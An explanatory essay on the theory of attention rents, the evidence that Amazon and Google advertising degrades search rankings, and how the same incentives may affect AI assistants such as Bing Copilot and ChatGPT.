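# Attention rents in search and online marketplaces, and the warning for AI assistants

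## What an attention rent is and how a platform collects one

An attention rent is the extra time or the worse choices that a digital platform imposes on its users by showing them something other than its best results. For example, a shopper looking for a kettle may have to scroll past a screen of advertisements to find the right one, or may buy the first one advertised when they would have been happier with one further down. Researchers at University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose (UCL IIPP) developed the idea between 2021 and 2024 while studying how large platforms profit from deciding what people see. They argue that Amazon and Google first won users with good rankings and later gave the best places to whoever paid. They expect the companies behind AI assistants, which answer a question directly instead of listing links, to face the same incentives.

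Four people did most of this research, in changing combinations. Tim O'Reilly runs the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, and Ilan Strauss, Mariana Mazzucato and Josh Ryan-Collins are economists. Mazzucato, Ryan-Collins and Gouzoulis (2023) laid the groundwork in *Mapping modern economic rents*, where they set out to separate the rents that support innovation from those that feed stagnation and inequality. All four wrote the paper on disclosure, *Regulating Big Tech* (Mazzucato, Strauss and colleagues, 2023). O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato set out the theory of attention rents in a 2024 article in *Data & Policy*. Cambridge University Press' *Algorithmic rents* summarizes that article for a general audience. The same three applied the theory to competition law in *Amazon's Algorithmic Rents* (Strauss, O'Reilly and Mazzucato, 2024). The most readable version is an essay by O'Reilly alone,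 *Rising Tide Rents and Robber Baron Rents* (O'Reilly, 2024).

### Two kinds of rent

An economic rent is income above what a competitive market would pay, which someone receives because they control something scarce. O'Reilly gives the example of a patented drug. The manufacturer can charge a high price while the patent lasts. When the patent expires, generic versions enter the market and the price drops. The size of the drop shows how large the rent was.

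O'Reilly also quotes a definition by Mazzucato and Ryan-Collins, who call a reward a rent when it exceeds the recipient's contribution to creating value. The two definitions can give different answers. The first counts the whole patent premium as rent because it exceeds the generic price, but under the second, some of the premium may be fair pay for finding the drug. Markets show the price of a generic pill but not how much the manufacturer deserved for its discovery, so the second definition requires a judgment that the first avoids. The same difficulty arises in deciding how much of a search engine's advertising revenue is fair pay.

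Economists have disagreed about rents. Adam Smith, David Ricardo and John Stuart Mill lived among landowners who took much of what tenants grew, and they regarded rent as a lasting source of inequality. Much twentieth-century economics treated it as a passing anomaly that competition would remove. Joseph Schumpeter thought it could be useful, because the prospect of earning outsized profits until others catch up encourages innovation. O'Reilly draws on this history to distinguish two kinds of rent. "Rising tide rents" are the high profits of a company that solves a new problem and also benefits suppliers, intermediaries and even some competitors. "Robber baron rents" come from power over people who have no alternative, as when a baron sent troops to collect a share of the harvest. In his account, a company tends to move from the first to the second once its market stops growing, though this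 claim about timing needs its own evidence.

The labels are hard to apply to a company's accounts because a company can collect both kinds of rent at once, from the same page, if its ranking is still better than anyone else's and it also charges sellers to appear in it. To tell the two apart, one has to look at how the company makes its money.

### From scarce attention to paid places

The argument starts from a 1971 talk by the political scientist Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts. Simon's neighbors had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit, and as the rabbits multiplied, the neighborhood ran short of lettuce. He said information consumes attention in the same way: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." Most of the cost of information therefore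 falls on the person who receives it. Simon urged friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them when they included the time they spent reading it. The result alarmed them, but they didn't cancel their subscriptions.

A system saves attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) retells Simon's case of a foreign ministry whose teletypes fell behind whenever world events picked up. The ministry bought faster printers, apparently without considering whether the minister could read any faster. A search engine that takes in billions of pages and returns ten links is the kind of system Simon had in mind when he said that filtering by "intelligent programs" would be the main part of the answer.

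Whoever runs the filter then controls attention, the scarce resource. Martin Shubik, one of Simon's fellow panelists, saw some of the danger and remarked that it is easy to swindle unwary people by giving them financial details they do not understand. Simon was less worried because he thought common sense protected people from the worst of their information environment. He recalled his father's advice never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. That advice is harder to follow when the seller also controls what information the buyer sees.

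The next premise is that users follow rank because rank has served them well. Positional bias is the tendency to click what is placed first, whatever its quality, and algorithmic authority is the habit of accepting a system's ranking or answer without checking it. Both habits are reasonable, since a shopper who inspected forty kettles to confirm that the first was the best would lose the time the ranking was supposed to save. In the lecture slides *Can advertising on Amazon create harms?*, Strauss (2024) connects this to Simon's older idea that institutions work partly by directing attention and by getting people to accept recommendations on authority. Strauss also cites a figure of 57% for the share of viewing time that goes to content "above the fold", the part of a page visible before scrolling. That figure is consistent with the premise but doesn't prove it, since people would also linger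 at the top if the best results were there. The important question is whether people keep clicking the top results when those results get worse, and the study of clicks on Amazon was an attempt to answer it.

The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, whom Strauss quotes, gives the standard reply from competition law, which is that online customers can switch sites with a click and compare products almost instantly and with little effort. Strauss and colleagues answer that this describes shoppers who compare products themselves. Those who leave the comparison to the platform's algorithm may keep clicking inferior results because they are at the top, and they have no second ranking to check the first against.

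The platform's own relevance ranking places organic results without payment, while a sponsored result holds its position because someone paid for it. Only a few places are visible at first glance, however long the page is, so a sponsored result put there pushes an organic one down. Small changes to this space can move a lot of traffic. Edelman and Lai report in *Google's Exclusive Flight Search OneBox* that when Google gave its own flight-search box a prominent place, clicks on unpaid results fell by 65% and clicks on paid links rose by 85%.

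None of this would be profitable if users left. A platform's advertising revenue is roughly the number of visits multiplied by the revenue per visit. Moving an advertisement up the page raises revenue per visit but, if users mind, reduces visits. Suppose the move raises revenue per visit by 5% and reduces visits by 2%. Total revenue is then 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029 times what it was, so the platform earns 2.9% more from a worse page. It can keep making such changes until the next one would lose as much revenue from fewer visits as it gains from higher revenue per visit. It reaches that point later if its users have no good alternative, which gives it market power. Strauss and colleagues call a platform dominant when it can disregard some of its ecosystem's information about the products on offer and still profit.

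Economists call steering users toward products they were not looking for "search diversion". In the mathematical model in Hagiu and Jullien's *Search Diversion and Platform Competition*, platforms divert users less than a monopolist would when competition is fierce, but more when it is mild. A crowded page is therefore poor evidence of monopoly, and the entry of one weak rival may increase diversion. Strauss doubts that more competition would cure many of the harms he describes, and leans toward consumer protection law.

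Finally, once sponsored results fill the visible part of the page, sellers whose products ranked well have to buy the visibility they used to earn. O'Reilly describes the platform's message as "pay us, or you'll effectively disappear from search." The money a platform collects from sellers or advertisers who must pay to be seen is the pecuniary rent. Users bear the attention rent, so only the pecuniary rent appears in a company's accounts.

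### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A page has four places, which draw 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of clicks regardless of what is in them. Four products are worth 10, 8, 6 and 4 to the user. In organic order, best first, the average click is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.0.

Now one seller buys first place and the products that had ranked above it each move down one.

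| Who buys first place | Order shown | Average value of a click | Loss to users | Does a seller pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 8.0 | 0 | No |
| Seller of the worst product | 4, 10, 8, 6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Seller of the second-best product | 8, 10, 6, 4 | 7.8 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Seller of the best product | 10, 8, 6, 4 | 8.0 | 0 | Yes |

If the worst product takes first place, users lose 15% of the value of a click. Selling that one place makes the page slightly worse than shuffling the four products at random, which would give an average of 7.0.

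When the seller of the best product pays to keep a place it used to get for free, the platform collects a pecuniary rent but imposes no attention rent. Users lose nothing, at least until the seller adds the cost to the price. A platform can also impose an attention rent without collecting a pecuniary one, by putting its own inferior product first. This worsens the page for users without charging any seller for the place.

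The example also suggests that the seller of the worst product has more reason to buy first place than the seller of the best product has to keep it. Out of 100 clicks, moving to first place would take the worst product from 10 to 40, a gain of 30. Losing first place would take the best product from 40 to 30, a loss of only 10. If every click earned the same profit, the seller of the worst product could bid three times as much. But a better product probably turns more of its clicks into sales, and an auction can weigh relevance as well as money, so the gap will often be smaller or reversed. The example's strongest assumption is that each place draws the same number of clicks whatever product is in it. If shoppers recognize a poor product and skip it, most of the loss disappears, along with most of the reason to buy first place.

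### Attention or data

The best-known critique of these companies, Shoshana Zuboff's account of "surveillance capitalism" (2020), treats data as the scarce resource. In her account, companies claim people's experience as raw material and turn it into data. They use some of the data to improve their services and the rest, which Zuboff calls "behavioral surplus", to predict what people will do. They sell these predictions to business customers. Because the surest prediction is one that the company helps to bring about, firms go on to nudge and herd people's behavior. O'Reilly says the same firms control and monopolize attention, not data.

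The two accounts overlap, since data about users makes a targeted advertisement worth more, but they lead to different judgments of particular cases. If a shopping site keeps no record of its visitors and sells first place for the word "kettle" to the highest bidder, there is little wrong with it under Zuboff's theory but a great deal wrong under the attention-rent theory. The judgments are reversed for a site that tracks its visitors closely and uses everything it learns to show each of them the best kettle. O'Reilly counts such use of location, past searches and purchase history among the things that made Google and Amazon good. A privacy law could therefore succeed completely without reducing attention rents.

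### Whether the organic ranking is a fair yardstick

The arithmetic above uses known product values. Because the true values of real products are unknown, measuring an attention rent in practice uses the platform's own estimate of them. Strauss calls the organic algorithm the "constant against which competition occurs", and the size of the rent is the difference between the page that algorithm would have produced and the page the user got. Critics of Amazon therefore don't have to decide which kettles are good, because Amazon has already ranked them and they can show where it departed from its own ranking.

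But the organic ranking is not a very stable baseline. Amazon's ranking takes account of popularity, and advertising makes products popular. A seller who buys a prominent place in March sells more in March and may rank higher without paying in April, so the organic order partly reflects past advertising. A good new product with no sales history ranks lower than it should. A company could also rewrite the organic formula to favor whatever earns it the most. Sponsored and organic results would then look much alike, and the measured rent would shrink even though users were worse off. O'Reilly's partial answer is to record what good results look like early, while companies are still trying to please users, and to judge later pages against that record. This would help to catch a rewritten formula, but it does less about the effect of advertising on popularity and rank, which is present from the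 start.

Advertisements can also give buyers information they would otherwise have to search for, a view supported by the economist George Stigler's 1961 work. Steven Salop argued in 1976 that when information is hard to get, even small firms can charge more than a competitive price. By that argument, anything that makes searching easier looks valuable. Strauss replies that these theories assume information is scarce. He questions whether an advertisement adds any information on a marketplace that already lists and ranks every product.

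Sponsored results sometimes help users. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes a large field experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang on a widely used American search engine. People who saw less search advertising used the engine less, and the newest websites lost about 10% of their traffic. These results are evidence against treating every sponsored result as a loss to the user. Strauss's reply is persuasive for a kettle with four thousand reviews, but weak for a site that opened last month, because the ranking algorithm has little data on it.

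The remaining objection is that a free service needs advertisements or some other source of income. One alternative for a search engine is to charge users for access, and Jullien and Hagiu find in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* that platforms that do this have weaker incentives to divert those users. The objection is stronger for Google Search, which is free to users, than for Amazon, which already collects fees from outside sellers.

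The organic benchmark also doesn't quite match the economic meaning of "rent". An economic rent is income above a competitive level, and a platform in a competitive market might well carry some advertising. The organic benchmark sets the acceptable amount at zero, or at least measures from there, so it counts ordinary payment for a service together with any excess. Strauss's slides leave open whether to use a price or profit benchmark or an organic one, and the authors admit that a fair level of monetization is hard to determine. Their method is more reliable for tracking changes than for judging whether a given level is fair. If the page users get moves steadily further from the one the platform's own ranking would have given them, that change is worth explaining even when nobody can say how much advertising would have been fair.

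## What the evidence shows about Amazon and Google rankings

### The Amazon click study

Amazon can list the same product twice on one page, once as an advertisement and once in its organic place. Outside researchers can therefore see how highly Amazon's own algorithm ranks a product whose seller paid to put it somewhere else. In *Behind the Clicks*, Rock, Strauss and colleagues (2023), including O'Reilly and Mazzucato, studied whether Amazon shoppers keep clicking the top results when better ones are available. They first released the study as a UCL working paper and published a revised version in *Information Economics and Policy* in 2024.

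Researchers analyzed more than 2,000 searches on Amazon's marketplace. For each search, they looked at the price, quality and screen position of the three products that shoppers clicked most. Position alone is a crude measure of visibility because some listings stand out more than their neighbors, so the researchers adjusted it for prominence on the screen and called the result "attention share." They then used a regression to estimate how strongly clicks varied with attention share, price and relevance, holding the other factors constant.

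Attention share and relevance both strongly predicted clicks. But in the five most prominent places, four of which were typically advertisements, shoppers were less sensitive to relevance and price. On average, the most-clicked advertisements cost 17% more than the most-clicked organic results and were a third less relevant. O'Reilly describes the relevance gap as a difference in rank under Amazon's own algorithm, which weighs quality, price and popularity.

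The 2023 working paper reported that neither lower relevance nor a higher price significantly swayed users among the top five results. The published journal article makes the weaker claim that users are less sensitive to both there. This is easier to believe, since a statistically insignificant effect can still be real. It also implies some limit on how bad the top result can get, whereas a platform could sell the top place to anyone if shoppers ignored quality altogether.

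The sample contains only products that attracted many clicks, so it leaves out overpriced advertisements that everyone skipped and probably makes shoppers look less careful than they are. Amazon also doesn't assign positions at random. It ranks products partly by how well they sell, so the top organic results would get more clicks even if shoppers ignored the order. Clicks also aren't purchases, and someone who opens an expensive listing, sees the price and goes back has lost only a few seconds.

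*The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising* (Yu, 2024) fills some of these gaps with a larger dataset. Yu searched Amazon for several thousand popular keywords six times a day over two months in 2022, and recorded the first page of results for more than a million searches. The top advertised products cost 16% more than their organic counterparts, nearly the gap that Rock and colleagues found. Yu also estimated sales, which changed when a product's organic rank changed from one day to the next, so position affects what people buy as well as what they click. On average, buyers valued advertised products less than organic products in similar places. The advertised products often cost less to supply, but paying for the advertisements more than canceled that advantage. This is consistent with O'Reilly's claim that sellers pass some of the cost on to customers.

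Neither study can show that Amazon's results got worse over time, because each covers a single period. The gap between advertised and organic products may have been wider or narrower five years earlier. Measuring a decline would require repeating the same searches over many years and recording prices and organic ranks, and Amazon doesn't publish such data.

### How the pages changed

According to O'Reilly, Amazon launched its marketplace advertising business in 2016. The research firm Marketplace Pulse found that only four of the first twenty products a shopper sees on Amazon were organic. O'Reilly overstated this finding in 2024 when he wrote that a typical page of results had sixteen advertisements and only four organic results, since a page is much longer than twenty products. Yu counted 60 standard places on a desktop page, of which Amazon usually sold 12, most often places 1–4, 17–18,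 31–33 and 58–60. By that count, only six of the first twenty places are advertisements. Yu left out carousels, the sideways-scrolling strips of extra products, which probably explains much of the difference.

In both counts, organic results get little of the space at the top. In Yu's data, advertisements usually fill the whole first row. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) describes a search for baby wipes in which the first four results were all advertisements. It also cites a survey in which almost half of Amazon's customers could not tell sponsored results from organic ones. The layout seems to have lasted. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports on Amazon searches repeated every three hours from April 2024 to April 2025, in which most sponsored listings appeared near the top.

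Amazon's advertising revenue grew from less than $3 billion in 2016 to $37.7 billion in 2022 and $46.9 billion in 2023. Columbia Business School's *Online Shopping Insights* (2025) reports a further 19% rise in the third quarter of 2024. These totals don't show how much of the growth came from selling more places and how much from charging more per click. In Yu's simplified description of the auction, each winning seller pays the next-highest bid, so the price per click can rise while the page stays the same. If the top bids for "kettle" are $1.50 and $1.20, the winner pays $1.20 a click. If a new seller then bids $1.40, the winner pays $1.40 for the same place, which raises the pecuniary rent without changing what the shopper sees in first place.

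Google once placed advertisements around the organic results and used a different color to distinguish them. O'Reilly writes that from around 2011 the advertisements took up more of the page and their labels became subtler. On a phone, a user may now have to scroll several times to reach the first organic result. But a very large share of Google searches carry no advertisements, so the harm falls mainly on commercial searches. He considers it smaller than the harm at Amazon.

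Labels affect how often people click advertisements. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising Disclosures*, randomly changed the label on search advertisements to "Paid Advertisements" for some users. Those users clicked 25% fewer advertisements than people who saw "Sponsored links" and 27% fewer than people who saw "Ads". So some users click an advertisement only because they haven't recognized it as one, which casts doubt on the idea that people click sponsored results because they find them useful.

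The best evidence on how rankings change over time concerns Amazon's own products. Waldfogel (2024) tracked weekly rankings on 22 Amazon sites and compared Amazon's products with similar products. In October 2023, Amazon's products fell about ten places relative to the others. A month earlier, the European Union had designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", subjecting it to stricter rules, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued it. The change shows that organic rankings can shift quickly for reasons unrelated to the products, though the timing doesn't prove that legal pressure caused it.

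Amazon has also favored its own sales without charging for placement. Chen and Tsai (2021), in *Steering via Algorithmic Recommendations*, examined the "Frequently Bought Together" suggestions for 6.7 million products. When Amazon ran out of a product that other sellers still had in stock, the site became 8 percentage points less likely to recommend it. Suggestions that led to Amazon's products were also less effective at producing sales. Still, removing Amazon's products would not necessarily help shoppers. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, when researchers hid Amazon's own brands, shoppers switched to similar products and searched no harder than before.

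### Whether slower growth explains the change

O'Reilly's explanation is that the market matured. Once most people in rich countries were online, companies whose share prices depended on rapid growth had to earn more from their existing users. The share of American adults using the internet rose from about 60% in 2000 to nearly 80% in 2011 and 82% by the end of 2012, then leveled off at 83% in 2013 and 2014.

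Google's dates fit this explanation only loosely. Its advertisements began to take over the page around 2011, roughly two years before internet use leveled off. O'Reilly says the slowdown was already obvious by 2010, and managers may well have acted before it arrived. But if the explanation allows for that, almost any date will fit it.

Amazon started selling marketplace advertisements in 2016, after internet use had leveled off, as O'Reilly's account predicts. But the share of adults online is a poor measure of Amazon's own growth. Chen and Tsai put its total sales, including those of outside sellers, at $277 billion in 2018, and Yu puts them at more than $700 billion in 2023. Sales therefore grew to about two and a half times their 2018 level while the advertising business was growing rapidly. O'Reilly's account fits better at the end of 2023, when online sales were up 9% on the year before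 and advertising sales were up 27%, but by then Amazon had been selling these advertisements for seven years.

A simpler explanation is that selling placement in results is very profitable and companies start doing it once they learn how. O'Reilly comes close to saying this when he writes that Amazon was late to advertising but "went all in" once it discovered it. Instacart, a grocery-delivery company that went public only in 2023, earned nearly 30% of its revenue that year from advertisements. If slow growth is the cause, a fast-growing platform has little reason to degrade its results yet, but growth offers users no protection if profit is reason enough. The dates fit the simpler explanation better, though a proper test would compare each company's ad load with its own user growth, year by year.

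### Experiments that varied the advertisements

Field experiments avoid the main weakness of the click study, because the platform decides at random who sees which page. Simonov and Hill (2018), in *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, used random variation in the ads Bing showed people who searched for a company by name. A rival in the top ad slot took 6–20% of the company's traffic. If the company bought that slot itself, rivals took only 1–3%. Of the people who clicked a rival's ad, 42.6% returned to Bing within 30 seconds, compared with 3.6–6% of those who clicked the company's own link.

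This shows both the pecuniary rent and the attention rent almost directly. The company must pay to keep visitors who were already looking for it, and many of those who end up at a rival have wasted a click. They lost little time because they knew which company they wanted and could see the mistake at once. Someone who searches for "kettle" may never find out that a better one was ranked lower.

However, shoppers do not rely on position alone. *Do Sellers Benefit from Sponsored Product Listings?* compared sponsored and organic listings of the same product in the same position on a marketplace's mobile app. Near the top of the page, shoppers preferred the organic listing, apparently because they found it more credible. Further down, they had no preference. Even so, the paper's simulation showed that a seller could profit by swapping a low organic position for a high sponsored one.

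The theory's central commercial claim is that a worse page can earn more money. Moshary (2025), in *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?*, tested this on an unnamed e-commerce platform by removing all search advertisements for 3% of visitors. Advertisements took sales from organic listings and reduced the total number of transactions, but the platform still earned more overall because its advertising revenue exceeded the lost commissions. The attention-rent theory predicts this result, although a lost transaction isn't always a loss to the shopper, who may have bought the same thing elsewhere.

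*The Impact of "Retail Media" on Online Marketplaces*, by Vibhanshu Abhishek, Kinshuk Jerath and Siddhartha Sharma, reports a milder result at Flipkart, a large Indian marketplace. For eight days, the researchers divided about 1.2 million users into three groups and varied the share of sponsored listings from 16% to 26%. In electronics, the advertisements drew fewer clicks and purchases than the organic listings they replaced, while nearby organic listings did better. In clothing and footwear, the opposite happened. The researchers suggest that Flipkart's algorithm has less information about the relevance of clothes and shoes than their sellers do. Within each category the gains and losses offset each other, so the extra advertisements changed neither total clicks nor total purchases.

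Purchases did not change over eight days, which is not an improvement, although Columbia Business School announced this study with the headline that sponsored listings "actually improve buying experience". The study doesn't contradict Moshary's, because Moshary compared a page with advertisements to one with none, while every group at Flipkart saw some. It weakens the claim that sponsored results are generally worse than the organic ones they displace, because the sponsored results were better in two of the three categories.

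The most favorable evidence for advertising comes from *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* (Sahni and Zhang, 2020), which reports an experiment on 3.3 million search-engine users. For two months, the engine moved some advertisements from the main column to the side of the page for one group and kept the usual page for another. The usual page had 20% more advertisements in the main column. People who saw it clicked 4.2% more advertisements and 0.78% fewer organic results, and they made 2.47% more searches. The engine's revenue was between 4.3% and 14.6% higher.

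More searching can be a bad sign, since people also search again when the first page doesn't have what they want. Sahni and Zhang therefore also counted sessions, starting a new one whenever a user returned after more than 30 minutes. The number of sessions increased too. The increase in use was larger among people who had earlier searched for a competing engine and could presumably leave more easily. It was also larger for searches whose organic results were repetitive or had drawn few clicks. Both patterns suggest the advertisements supplied something the organic results lacked.

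But the experiment tested only a modest change to one engine's page, and the benefits of that change may not extend to a phone screen that shows only advertisements. A coding error also excluded frequent users from the analysis.

Most of these experiments judge harm by what users do, but people may keep using a service that harms them if they have no better alternative. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 Facebook users to install a browser extension. Hiding 82% of the advertisements increased the time people spent on Facebook by only 6%. The advertisements may have hardly bothered them, or they may have had no better alternative. Either way, the company has little to lose by showing more. Facebook is not a search engine, but the same ambiguity applies to Flipkart's shoppers, who carried on as before when the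 number of advertisements rose.

Yu used a model to estimate what would happen if Amazon replaced all its sponsored listings with organic ones. If Amazon kept its commission unchanged, consumers would be 12.6% better off, sellers' profits would rise by 14.1% and Amazon's revenue would fall by 14.8%. But the model predicts that Amazon would respond by raising its commission by 4.7 percentage points, leaving consumers 4.3% worse off and sellers' profits 8.4% lower than they are now. A ban on advertisements might therefore just move the pecuniary rent into another fee. Yu finds that consumers and sellers would do best with some sponsored listings, but fewer than Amazon has now, and suggests a cap.

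Yu's model assumes that shoppers can accurately judge the products they consider. Under the attention-rent theory, they can't, at least for products at the top of the page. If people buy an advertised kettle because they trust its position, the model counts their misplaced trust as satisfaction and makes advertising look better than it is. Yu tried several versions that partly relaxed this assumption, and the overall pattern held.

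### The US cases against Google and Amazon

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that accompany it. He found that Google could raise the price of these ads without meaningful pressure from competitors. He also cited a 2020 internal study in which Google concluded that it would not lose search revenue if it significantly reduced the quality of its search engine. That conclusion comes close to Strauss and colleagues' definition of dominance, under which a platform can disregard information about what is on offer and still profit.

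Mehta ruled that Google broke the law through the contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. He did not find that Google had filled its pages with inferior advertisements, and he considered its search engine the best available. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts of this kind and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors and disclose material changes to its advertising auctions, but he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

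The case against Amazon deals more directly with the quality of results, but its claims are still allegations. The FTC alleges, in words Yu quotes, that Amazon replaces "relevant, organic search results with paid advertisements" and deliberately increases "junk ads". The complaint also alleges that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, told executives to accept more "defects", the company's term for irrelevant advertisements, because they brought in more money. Amazon denies breaking the law. In 2024 Judge John Chun dismissed some of the claims under state law but let the main case proceed. A judge at that stage assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so his decision did not establish whether Amazon's advertisements had made its search results worse. The court later set the trial for February 2027.

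## Why the authors expect the same from AI assistants, and what has happened so far

O'Reilly, Strauss and Mazzucato applied their argument to AI assistants in April 2024, nearly two years before ChatGPT carried its first advertisement. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2024) told the European Commission in *Monetization Risks in AI Systems* that advertising would probably degrade the information in AI systems much as it had degraded search and recommendations. In the same month, O'Reilly said he did not think AI companies would be immune to the incentives that had turned earlier technology companies against their users and suppliers.

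Strauss and colleagues expect algorithmic authority to go further with assistants than it did with search engines because assistants can do more of the user's thinking. Assistants also depend on other people's work, as Google depends on websites and Amazon on merchants. O'Reilly warns that when a platform answers users directly, it competes with the people who supplied the information and gives them less reason to keep producing it. AI companies also face the same pressure from investors to keep growing, and executives paid in stock options feel it personally. O'Reilly expects these companies to follow the same cycle and to start extracting value only after the market consolidates.

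The comparison with search is imperfect because an assistant often recommends one kettle and stops, while a shopper on Amazon can scroll past an advertised kettle to the organic results. If the assistant's recommendation is biased, the user loses no time scrolling, so the whole attention rent consists of a worse choice. Researchers also have no organic list beside the answer to compare it with, which is the comparison that made the Amazon click study possible.

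An assistant's answers also vary from one run to the next, which makes bias hard to detect. Suppose an assistant recommends a kettle in 30% of its answers to the same question, and a paid change raises this to 35%. A researcher would need about 1,400 answers from before the change and 1,400 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the researcher could not tell whether a payment or a routine update caused the difference.

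Assistants have one advantage for users over search engines and marketplaces, which is that users can ask for a product's drawbacks and get them in a few seconds. People who trust the first answer may not ask, though.

### How payment could enter an answer

The simplest method is to put a labeled advertisement next to the answer without changing the answer itself.

Strauss and colleagues point out that a company could also let businesses bid for a place among the documents an assistant reads. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection for the documents most similar to the user's question, and the language model writes its answer using the question and those documents. If a kettle maker paid to have its brochure among the five documents retrieved, the model could summarize the brochure accurately and still give worse advice than it would have given from five independent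 reviews. The user would see only a fluent answer, but an auditor could still find the payment because the retrieval step ranks documents by rules that people can inspect.

A company could also accept payment to include material in the training data or to reward the model during training for favoring a sponsor. The resulting preference would be spread across the model's parameters, so neither the retrieval records nor the answer would reveal it. Auditors would have to examine the training data or run many comparisons like the one above.

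### Bing Copilot in early 2024

The authors tested their concerns on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, by asking it where to buy a pair of Bose headphones. They found that it already carried advertising. When a user hovered over a recommended shop, a box opened with a paid link above an organic one, and the word "ad" was barely visible. Shopping ads also separated the generated text from its footnotes. A useful comparison of prices and reviews, apparently unpaid, came at the very bottom.

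Between February 19 and March 1, 2024, the researchers asked Copilot where to buy each of 109 electronics products so they could compare the links in its footnotes with Bing's organic search results. They could make this comparison for only 52 products, because only those answers included the Bing query needed to repeat the search.

They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of links two lists share by the number of distinct links in the two lists combined. In one test with the Bose headphones, Copilot's footnotes linked to Best Buy, Bose (twice) and Bing, while Bing Search listed Best Buy, Amazon, Target and Bose. If each website counts once, the lists share two of five sites, so the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4.

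Only two of the 52 products had identical sets of links, and half of the products had an overlap of 0.35 or less. The researchers cut both lists to the same length, and two lists of equal length that share half their links score only 0.33, so a score of 0.35 means that about half of Copilot's sources also appeared in Bing's list.

The mismatch doesn't show that anyone paid to be a source. Copilot seemed to give more weight to the manufacturer's site and less to large retailers, which could be a reasonable choice. Some of the difference may also be chance, since Bing's list changed when the researchers repeated the headphone search. They would have needed to measure how much Copilot's sources overlapped between runs to account for this. Strauss and colleagues call their results tentative and argue only that unexplained differences could hide payments. Their evidence on visible advertisements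 is much better, and shows that an assistant was selling attention by March 2024.

### Pages read and pages cited

A second study from the same research group, published in 2026, measured AI assistants' attribution gap, which is the number of relevant web pages an assistant read for an answer minus the number it cited. An assistant that read ten relevant pages and cited six would have a gap of four.

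The researchers used 13,929 answers that people received in March and April 2025 on LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same question. The answers came from 11 models with web search: four versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, five of Perplexity's Sonar and two of Google's Gemini (2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro). The researchers counted every page in a model's search log as relevant and ignored citations that did not match the log. They then estimated the gap for a typical current affairs question with five pages in the log.

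| Models | Chance of at least one uncited page | Expected number of uncited pages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 10.5% | 0.18 |
| Google Gemini | 70.3% | 3.04 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 99.3% | 3.12 |

Gemini gave no citations in 92% of its answers, compared with 25% for GPT-4o. Sonar cited more pages than either but also read far more, typically about ten per question. The gap between pages read and pages cited was 76% larger for shopping and other commercial questions than for the rest, and visits from commercial questions are worth the most to websites.

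GPT-4o's low figure is probably misleading. About 7% of its citations were to pages missing from its own log, and OpenAI's consumer product showed many more visits than the logs did. The researchers suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs to little more than the pages its models cited, which would make the gap almost disappear. Logs can also exaggerate the gap by including pages that the model opened but didn't use. A model that doesn't search has a gap of zero, as Gemini did on the 34% of questions for which it logged no search.

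The study makes a more convincing case that companies could do better. When the researchers compared models that had answered the same question, each extra page read produced between 0.19 and 0.45 extra citations. Both the weakest and the strongest results came from versions of Sonar, so the difference depends on how a company designs its product. But when a page goes uncited, the publisher loses and the user may still have received the best possible answer, so the missing citation isn't an attention rent. The study supports the authors' concern about suppliers but doesn't show whether payment distorts what assistants tell users.

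### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI set out its rules for advertising in January 2026, before it sold any advertisements. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that advertisements would not influence answers and would always be separate and labeled. It also promised to put user trust ahead of revenue and to keep offering a way to avoid advertisements.

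The test began in the United States on February 9, 2026, for logged-in adults on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they had interacted with before. Advertisers received only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. The company kept ads away from topics such as health and politics, and free users could turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" but gave no figures.

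The business then grew quickly. By October it covered 89 countries, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that more than 100,000 businesses had advertised, up from the 20,000 that The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives for late August. Revenue reached a pace of $1 billion a year in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports a pace of $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, November 30. The last figure may reflect a seasonal peak. Even at that pace, the business would bring in about $2.50 a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, many of whom see no advertisements.

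The advertisements first appeared as labeled text links below the answer. In October OpenAI announced a test of larger picture advertisements. These appear while users wait for ChatGPT to generate an image (Schoon, 2026, *ChatGPT is adding new ads*). Users would have spent that time waiting anyway, so the advertisements take little extra attention unless the company starts to benefit from longer waits. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans still saw no advertisements, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

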